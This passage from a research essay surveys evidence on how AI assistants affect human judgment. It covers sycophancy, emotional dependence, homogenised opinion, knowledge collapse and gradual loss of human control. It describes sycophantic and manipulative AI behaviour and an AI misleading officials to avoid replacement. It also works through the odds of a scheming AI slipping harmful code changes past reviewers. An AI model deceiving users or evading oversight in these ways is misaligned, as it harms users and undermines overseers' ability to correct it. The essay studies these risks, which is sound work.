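Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Most of them went on believing it, and some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their values. These include the users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

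These figures probably miss many cases, because a user who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. They may also include false alarms. For example, a woman who says her former partner is following her may be right, and neither Claude nor the researchers could check.

The problem appears to have grown. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common. It rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months. Users were also asking about personal matters more often, but this explains only part of the increase, because the rate rose within those topics too. The researchers do not claim to know the cause. People may have become more willing to confide in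 Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations. As models improve, users may also complain less about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those they rate.

The researchers, two of them from Anthropic, used the company's models to rate conversations with its product. Anthropic has an interest in low figures, although the paper includes findings that are bad for the company. These ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Outsiders cannot check the private conversations, though they can apply the published rating instructions to other assistants.

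### Whether users want to defer

Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, perhaps because they enjoyed something in the moment that they would later regret, or perhaps because they really wanted somebody else to decide.

Ratings were below average for conversations that showed users had acted against their values, which suggests that some people dislike the result once they recognise it. But ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. A good rating is therefore weak evidence that a conversation did no harm.

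The second explanation is also plausible. A man who has spent all day caring for his father may want someone to tell him which care home to choose, and may still be glad a year later that he asked. If he regularly delegated important decisions, the researchers' scale would count this as moderate potential, even if he had thought carefully about delegating them. Yet he might well endorse the arrangement and be able to check the advice and take the decision back, which would meet the test for acceptable delegation.

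The ratings cannot show which explanation is right, because users rated a whole conversation soon after having it and never saw a different answer. Researchers could ask the same people to rate the conversation again after a month. They could also let users try an assistant that gives verdicts and one that helps them reach their own, then see which they keep.

Companies use this kind of feedback to train assistants, so it can affect how future models behave. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which scores answers by how good people are likely to find them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. This suggests that training with such a model would neither make the problem much worse nor fix it.

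### What flattery does

Experiments on sycophancy provide better evidence, because researchers can randomly decide who gets a flattering assistant. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

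This supports the view that people can like advice that harms them, since few people in a quarrel want to become less reasonable. But the researchers measured participants' intentions rather than their actions, and some may have apologised later. Others may have been right all along, and for a woman whose partner bullies her, becoming less willing to apologise could be an improvement.

Users may not realise that they are being flattered. Steve Rathje and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025) that short political conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and one that challenged them as biased. Someone who thinks this way will probably check the challenging chatbot's claims more carefully, even if the agreeable one is less accurate.

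### Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

A person may also defer to a chatbot because she is attached to it. In Sharma and colleagues' data, some users treated Claude as a partner or therapist, and one group of conversations included people who asked whether to shower or eat first. Companion chatbots are designed for such attachment, but it can also develop by accident. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied posts in an online forum for people with AI partners and found that several had first used the chatbot for practical tasks.

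The evidence on whether this harms people is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, based on a set of studies, one of which lasted a week. In the study by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier, though their use may not have caused the loneliness.

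Longer randomised trials have found little lasting benefit or harm to well-being. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had people in Britain discuss their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o. About three-quarters of them later said they had followed its advice, but after two or three weeks the participants' well-being was no higher than a control group's.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, even though using the chatbot had not improved their psychological or social health. Someone who enjoys a chatbot less but wants it more resembles Frankfurt's smoker, especially if she wishes she could stop.

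Attachment is not always a sign of lost autonomy. Sharma and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the heavily reliant users had no functioning support from family, friends or professionals. Some of these users may have withdrawn from people because of the chatbot, but others may have turned to it because they were already alone, and might have nobody to talk to without it.

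## Whether AI makes people's opinions more alike

If millions of people accept answers from the same few AI systems, their opinions might become more alike. People who worry about this often combine three claims: that AI makes writing more alike, that it changes what people believe, and that it leaves a society with fewer independent judgments. Each can be true without the others. A thousand residents might use ChatGPT to write nearly identical letters against a bypass that each had already decided to oppose. Assistants might persuade half of them to oppose the bypass and half to support it, which would change opinions without making them more alike. Or the residents might still disagree about the bypass while all relying on the same wrong traffic forecast.

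### What AI writes and helps people write

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how varied AI answers are when a request has no single right answer. They gave every model 100 such requests, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the replies were, with 1 as the maximum. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the average score was above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most replies compared it to a river.

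Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor request with 15 models, most of them newer, and found a river in 80.5 per cent of the replies. But replies about time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. They also showed that the 0.8 threshold is easy to exceed, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even replies that expressed different ideas exceeded it 20 to 32 per cent of the time. The replies in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither team asked people for metaphors, and many people would presumably think of a river too.

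*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev found human-written essays added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

People who get ideas from AI also produce more similar work, even when the work is rated better on average. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one story idea from GPT-4, others could request up to five, and the rest worked alone. Readers who did not know which writers had used AI rated stories by those offered five ideas 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than stories written without AI, and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed. The least creative writers gained most. But stories by people with access to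 AI were also more similar to one another, by less than one point on a 100-point scale, about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies and found the same pattern. AI help raised people's creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and reduced the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. Only a minority of the studies measured diversity, so the second figure is less certain. Writers have little reason to care whether their stories resemble others they will never read, so each can gain from using AI while readers end up with less variety. These results concern originality and don't show whether AI makes people think less independently.

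### Writing outside the laboratory

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, and found that the complexity of the writing varied less from one text to another after ChatGPT appeared. AI may not have caused all of the decline. The abstracts had already been growing more alike, and variation among the news articles dropped as soon as ChatGPT was released, before many reporters could have adopted it. The share of AI-written texts predicted later changes in variation for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

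The researchers also had three models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT. This reduced the variation in the texts' complexity by 21 to 50 per cent but preserved most of their meaning. People's writing styles can therefore converge while they go on saying different things.

Grant proposals are better evidence that ideas are converging. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied proposals from two American universities and published awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated how much of each summary AI had written and how far it differed from projects the agency had funded the year before. They then compared each scientist's proposals with one another. Awards with high AI use ranked lower for distinctiveness than awards with low use, by about five percentage points at the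 NSF and four at the NIH.

To test whether this reflected only a shared writing style, Qian and colleagues had AI rewrite summaries from 2021. The rewritten versions were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, which suggests the projects themselves were more alike. AI may not have caused this similarity, since a scientist might write her boldest proposal herself and use AI for a routine one. Scientists may also have a reason to accept the similarity, because NIH proposals with high AI use were about four percentage points more likely to get funding.

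### From shared words to shared opinions

People often let AI put their political opinions into words. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political issues, and an AI wrote a paragraph for each. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed it only 23 per cent of the time, usually slightly. They may have thought it was accurate, or not cared enough to correct it.

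An assistant can also change the writer's opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set to favor one side. The researchers estimated that people with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue for that side in their sentences.

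Afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinion about as far in the other direction. Both shifts were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

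Laziness explains only part of this. People who wrote quickly followed the assistant more closely in their posts, but it also influenced those who spent four to six minutes. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which drew on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, offers another explanation. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then developed those suggestions. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

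Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, but Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues did in a 2026 follow-up with 2,582 people, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In one experiment, they recorded opinions weeks in advance on subjects such as the death penalty. People who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Warning people about the assistant's slant made no difference.

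In the other experiment, on standardised testing, opinions shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale, more than when people read the same arguments as a list. Even the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions ended up closer to the AI's position. People who disagreed with the AI had the most reason to reject its suggestions, which should have made this group look less persuaded. But the researchers measured opinions only over a short period.

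Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. The shift in opinion would have to last until polling day and change votes, and the experiments didn't test either.

These experiments also don't show that ordinary assistants make opinions converge. The researchers chose the slant, and the two assistants in the 2023 study pushed their users' opinions apart. For opinions to converge, popular assistants would have to lean the same way on the same question. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that they do, favouring the values of wealthier people in English-speaking and other rich countries. If so, AI might narrow opinion most where people's views are furthest from those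 values.

### How many independent judgments a crowd contains

A large group can judge a quantity well even if its members judge it badly, because some guess too high, others guess too low, and the mistakes partly cancel out. They cancel less if people make the same mistakes. Suppose that n people estimate the cost of a bridge. Each estimate has an error variance of v (the average squared error, if nobody is biased in advance), and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then:

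(v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

If m people made completely independent errors, the variance of their average would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgments that the group is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The decision theorists Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler used this result in 1985 to show how little extra information similar experts provide. With 1,000 people and r = 0.1, m is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Because m can never exceed 1/r, even a million people at that correlation provide only about as much information as 10 independent people.

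The correlation is between people's errors, not their answers, so nothing is lost if everyone agrees because everyone is right. The formula also doesn't apply to questions of taste or value where nobody can be mistaken.

Consulting the same adviser can make each person more accurate but the group as a whole less accurate. Suppose each person's estimate of the bridge is typically wrong by £10 million and an AI assistant's is typically wrong by £6 million. The assistant's error is unrelated to theirs. Everyone asks the assistant and averages its answer with their own estimate. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people whose errors were independent at first, and to 1,000 who already shared some errors, perhaps because they read the same newspapers.

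| Group | Typical error of one person | Correlation of errors | Independent judgments | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, without AI | £10m | 0 | 1,000 | £0.3m |
| Independent at first, with AI | £5.8m | 0.26 | 3.8 | £3.0m |
| Some shared errors, without AI | £10m | 0.10 | 9.9 | £3.2m |
| Some shared errors at first, with AI | £5.8m | 0.34 | 3.0 | £3.4m |

In the independent group, the assistant makes each person's estimate much better but the average almost ten times worse, because everyone shares the assistant's error. In the other group, the average barely changes, and it would improve if the assistant's typical error were £5 million instead of £6 million. A society therefore has less collective accuracy to lose in this way if its members mostly copied one another before AI, as in an information cascade.

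For a large group, the variance of the average is roughly r × v, so the assistant improves the average only if v falls by a larger factor than r rises. Small groups lose less when r rises, because fewer errors cancel out in them anyway. With the table's figures, the assistant improves the average of up to eight independent people and worsens it for nine or more. A family or a small board should probably use it, but a large forecasting survey might do better to collect people's estimates before they see the AI's.

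Many decisions are never averaged with other people's. A patient who wants to know whether her symptoms are serious should care about her own error, which the AI assistant reduces. Shared errors can still be dangerous, though. For example, society can cope more easily with a thousand savers who each choose a different bad pension fund than with a thousand who all choose the same one.

Researchers do not know how much AI makes people's opinions more alike in everyday life, but people can pick up an AI's errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. If many people consult the same biased system, their answers will shift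 in the same direction.

A single system is a particular problem if it also learns from its users. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that combines people's beliefs and passes the result back to them. In the model, separate systems trained on local or specialised information reliably improve learning, but replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. In practice, using several assistants would help less if they make the same mistakes, as the similarity between AI models suggests they might.

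### Models of knowledge collapse

Some economists and political scientists worry that AI could also reduce what a society knows. Andrew Peterson called this *knowledge collapse* and defined it as the "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). In his 2024 model, people can learn from the full range of human knowledge or, more cheaply, from an AI that leaves out unusual ideas. When the AI was 20 per cent cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when both options cost the same.

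That result depends on the assumption that AI answers come from the middle of what people know, but an assistant can also find an obscure book that its user would never have heard of. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article himself. His readers get the AI's choices in his words. This narrowing is not entirely new, since something similar happened when journalists relied on Google's top results.

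*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) focuses instead on the effort people put into learning. Its model assumes that a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, has to understand shares and bonds as well as how much risk she can tolerate (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). The model also assumes that people who study a problem for themselves learn about their own case and add a little to general knowledge. An AI that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to study. In the model, if people respond by putting in much less effort and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

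People can therefore end up worse off with a more accurate AI, even though it is sensible for each person to take its advice. Stone Center recommends a drastic policy of temporarily halting AI agents while public knowledge recovers, then permanently limiting their accuracy. It would be hard to persuade a patient to accept deliberately worse advice for the sake of public knowledge. The model also supports a more attractive policy of improving how people share what they learn.

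The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in February 2026, and its result depends on its assumptions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the collapse depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, which nobody measured. It also doubts the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in the model are all alike and its generations do not overlap. Real societies include older people who pass on what they know and enthusiasts who would study a subject whatever an AI could tell them.

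What people do when advice fails also matters. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers do well only while enough other people are still learning for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations in which Collins and colleagues added an AI to Rogers's model. The AI did not remove the problem, but the population benefited when people who had copied a bad answer could go back and learn for themselves. To override the AI in this way, people must notice its mistakes and still have the skill to do without it.

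### When AI corrects people or drives them apart

AI can also give people reasons to abandon a false belief. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to persuade them that the theory was false. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers found that the effect disappeared when the AI could not use facts and evidence.

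These conversations probably made people's opinions more alike, because the participants moved towards what most people already believed. But they did so after hearing answers to their own arguments, which is closer to independent thought than accepting a suggestion while typing.

The same method can spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Its arguments for the theories raised belief about as much as its arguments against them lowered it. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the theories.

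An AI can also supply the disagreement that a group lacks. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups an AI recommendation and a chatbot that could argue against it, and found that the chatbot could help them judge when to follow the recommendation. Asch found that even a dissenter who was wrong made others less likely to follow a majority, so an AI dissenter might help even when it is wrong. However, people have to want an AI that disagrees with them, and they may dismiss it as biased.

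Personalisation could push opinions further apart. In an experiment by Rathje and colleagues, agreeable chatbots made political views more extreme. If an assistant tailors its flattery to the politics of each user, a conservative and a liberal who live next door to each other may end up with less in common.

More disagreement would not necessarily mean more independent judgments. Suppose 1,000 people split into two equal camps, with errors correlated at 0.3 within each camp and uncorrelated between them. By the same reasoning as before, the group's judgments are equivalent to fewer than seven independent ones, even if the two camps often disagree.

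The evidence from outside the laboratory covers writing style and research proposals, and there does not yet seem to be a comparable study of the public's opinions. Researchers could conduct one by surveying the same people every year about their opinions and use of AI. They would need to include factual questions, such as how much of the national budget goes to foreign aid, and check whether people who use AI increasingly give the same wrong answers. If users' answers became more alike only because more of them were correct, there would be little to worry about.

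## Whether weakened judgment could help AI systems gain control

People who check AI less, and who pick up the same mistakes from it, might also be slow to notice that they were losing control of something important. The argument that this could end with AI systems, or the people behind them, running society has five steps:

1. People rely on AI for much of their work and thinking.
2. They lose the ability, or the habit, of checking what it gives them.
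3. They let it make decisions that they used to make themselves.
4. Companies, governments and other institutions stop needing people to take part.
5. People can no longer reverse the arrangement, even if they want to.

None of these steps makes the next one certain. A hospital can rely on AI to read scans and still have a radiologist look at every one. Institutions could also stop needing people whose judgment is as good as ever. A firm that replaces a skilled bookkeeper with cheaper software, for example, ends her influence over its accounts without weakening her judgment. Weakened judgment may therefore matter less for whether a loss of control begins than for whether people notice and undo it.

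### Three possible controllers

Suppose a city council uses an AI system to decide who gets its flats, and after some years no official checks the results. If the system had aims of its own, it might give officials misleading explanations so that they did not replace it. If the system's supplier were in control, it might quietly change the rules to suit landlords it does business with. Or nobody might be in control. Officials might have approved one small, sensible change each year until no one could say why families with a disabled child waited longer than others, or who was responsible for finding out.

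Evidence for one of these dangers is not evidence for the others. Better training might prevent an AI system from having aims that conflict with people's, but a perfectly obedient system would make the company or government that runs it more powerful. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how people can lose control without anyone taking it, as local decisions to delegate, many of them rational, add up. It defines humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Humanity has never had a central authority, so on this definition losing control would mean losing the ability to change course.

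### Butler, Forster and Russell

The English writer Samuel Butler made an early version of the argument in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He thought machines were evolving so fast that people would one day be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would still need people to look after them. He still urged readers, perhaps not quite seriously, to destroy every machine immediately, and added that if this was already impossible, the harm was done.

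In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the touch of a button. After generations of living this way, nobody understands the Machine as a whole. When it starts to fail, they complain about the spoiled music and bad air, then get used to them. Nobody can repair it, and when it stops, they die, without any tyrant or machine having plotted against them.

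The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this kind of decline *enfeeblement* in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimated that about 100 billion people have spent a total of roughly a trillion years teaching and learning what keeps civilisation going. They had to, because until now the knowledge of how to run it could survive only in human minds. If machines can run it instead, people lose a strong reason to learn, and after a few generations they might be unable to take over again. This could happen even if the machines did exactly what people wanted, so Russell thought the remedy was more cultural than technical.

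People keep up some skills that machines have overtaken because they enjoy them. Chess, for example, is still popular, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Far fewer people would learn to run a sewage works for that reason.

### Whether people still check AI's work

Software is a good place to test the early steps of the argument, because companies keep records of who wrote and who checked each change to their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 per cent of each company's new code. These figures come from the companies themselves, and all three sell AI that writes code. The figures also don't measure how many decisions AI makes, since a person may still choose what to build.

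Anthropic's figures for whole tasks are better evidence of who is in charge. The company reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can do all that without understanding what she approves. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of work done by AI models, and that he barely looks at raw code himself. This is one insider's impression, but he has little obvious reason to exaggerate.

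*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of *pull requests*, sets of changes that a developer submits for others to check before they become part of the product. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per engineer had almost doubled, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written.

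The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and people still approved about half without comment.

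This looks more like a shortage of time than a loss of judgment. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She was doing as much careful checking as before, but it covered a smaller share of the work. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI approve some changes by itself. That is a small, clear example of people handing over a decision, though the company could presumably take it back by changing a setting.

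The software did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly. AI reviewers may have caught problems that people missed, or human reviewers may not have been finding many. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

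Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in review comments in public AI projects, where anyone can see the reviews. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments per thousand lines fell by 64 per cent on code with signs of AI use and by 54 per cent on other code. Comments on the other code may have fallen because reviewers were too busy to comment on either kind, or because much of that code was also AI-generated but showed no signs of it. Neither study tested whether reviewers could still find mistakes if they had time to look.

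### Whether a capable system would need complacent people

Weakened judgment could decide whether an AI system gains control if the system cannot reliably outwit people who are paying attention. Suppose that an AI with aims of its own has to get ten harmful changes past human reviewers, and that people will shut it down if they catch one. If reviewers catch each change 30 per cent of the time, all ten get through about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰). If the reviewers grow careless and catch only 10 per cent, all ten get through about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Most stories of an AI takeover involve a more capable system that outwits even attentive people. If a system could write harmful changes that no reviewer would recognise, the reviewers' carelessness would make no difference.

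Experiments on persuasion suggest that AI can already influence people who have not become complacent. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to try to change people's minds about British policy issues in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, they moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

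AI also did better when money was at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, debaters who had practised against it did just as well. Messages with more factual claims persuaded people more, and when more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Few people could check dozens of claims during a chat, however good their judgment. Knowing the subject helped only a little, as AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0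 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A shift that small is far from control over what people think, although someone who talks to an assistant every day could hear the same argument repeatedly.

The researchers told the AI systems what to argue, so these experiments do not show that the systems have aims of their own. They are better evidence that AI could give more power to the people who run it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rich campaigns could benefit most. Even if every campaign had the same AI, its maker could favor some campaigns by deciding which positions it would argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a large one.

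### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose influence without any AI system trying to take it. It argues that institutions serve people fairly well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions have always needed people's work and thought. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

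Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what people spend money on. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would earn much less from work. They might still live well on investments or government payments, but companies would have more reason to build what AI systems need than what people want. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In their worst case, *absolute disempowerment*, AI outbids people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

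In culture, ideas have needed people to spread them, which has limited how harmful they could become. For example, the Shakers, an American Christian sect whose members gave up sex, have almost died out. Kulveit and colleagues think that if AI systems made and passed on most stories, arguments and beliefs, an idea could spread even if it ruined everybody who held it. This is probably the most speculative part of their argument, since most AI writing is still worth producing only if it has a human audience.

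Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. They also point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders. In October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march through Leipzig instead of firing on them. A government with automated weapons might not face the risk of refusal.

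The comparison with oil states has exceptions. Norway began producing oil in the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, as many countries are today. But Norway still taxes its citizens' wages and needs their work, so it does not show what would happen if a government needed neither their taxes nor their work.

Using one of these systems to correct another can leave people with less power elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against such taxes and change public opinion, as tobacco companies did when they fought regulation for decades. If the government then controlled what AI companies could publish in order to protect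 voters, it would have more power over what voters believed.

Competition drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets AI act faster, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. People could therefore lose power even if everyone were alert and unhappy about it, unlike Tocqueville's citizens, who give up theirs because they like to be looked after.

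Comfort plays a smaller part. AI companions that are always patient, plentiful entertainment and rising incomes could make people less inclined to object. Kulveit and colleagues also mention drugs that keep people in a pleasant state of mind, much like Huxley's soma, but they describe these as appearing after people have already lost economic power.

Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone, though their own measure concerns what happens to one person in one situation. Employers would still need some people while those teams last, so people may have some time to adjust.

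### Electricity, medicine and other things people depend on

People already depend on things they can neither make nor understand. A large city would be in serious trouble after a few days without electricity, and most patients cannot judge whether their surgeon is right. Yet people in democracies elect governments that regulate power companies and license doctors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that dependence need not lead to disempowerment, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge.

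This is a good answer to the claim that relying on AI must end in losing control to it, but a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because electricity did not make people unnecessary. It made factory workers more productive, and power stations needed engineers, who paid taxes and could go on strike. Medicine is a closer comparison, since patients hand over judgment as well as work. But patients rely on many different doctors, who can disagree with each other and who lose their licences for serious misconduct, while most users of AI assistants rely on a handful of companies.

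### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He thinks their account has too much feedback that makes the problem worse and none that holds it back. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the European Union, China and the United States, because their laws and institutions differ. He therefore expects several possible futures, some with violent conflict, instead of one smooth decline.

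Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He adds that predictions can affect whether they come true. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could instead lead people to stop it. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a *social singularity*, because people's reaction to powerful AI could change history before the AI arrives.

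Part of this criticism is mistaken, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the process and work together to stop it. They argue that those who resist will lose out to those who do not, and that a country that gives up AI to preserve its citizens' influence may end up with less influence in the world. They also recommend taxes, regulation and stronger democratic institutions, which would be pointless if they thought the public could do nothing. But Jedlička is right that they say much more about how such efforts could fail than about how they could succeed.

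The disagreement depends largely on how quickly those who show restraint fall behind their competitors. In 1847, Parliament limited women and teenagers in British textile mills to ten hours of work a day, and the industry continued to grow. That suggests a country can sometimes protect people without falling behind. However, mill owners needed their workers, just as film studios needed screenwriters in 2023. Strikes have worked because employers could not manage without the strikers for long, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that advantage. Past resistance is therefore better evidence about the next few years than about a time when AI can do nearly all the work.

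People might also fail to resist because they no longer mind. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it, so if AI gradually changed the culture, they might never feel that they had lost anything. The argument has the same weakness as Marcuse's theory of false needs, since a critic can treat anyone's contentment as a symptom of the problem. It also applies less to economic and political power, because people can, in principle, recognise when they are losing it, as *Memetic Capture* accepts. Someone who loses a job to AI, for example, will know that it has happened.

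In 2026, there was plenty of resistance, some of it from people who build AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to pace development of the most powerful systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Bodkin and colleagues also mention laws in New York and Illinois, a European code of practice and voluntary requirements from the White House.

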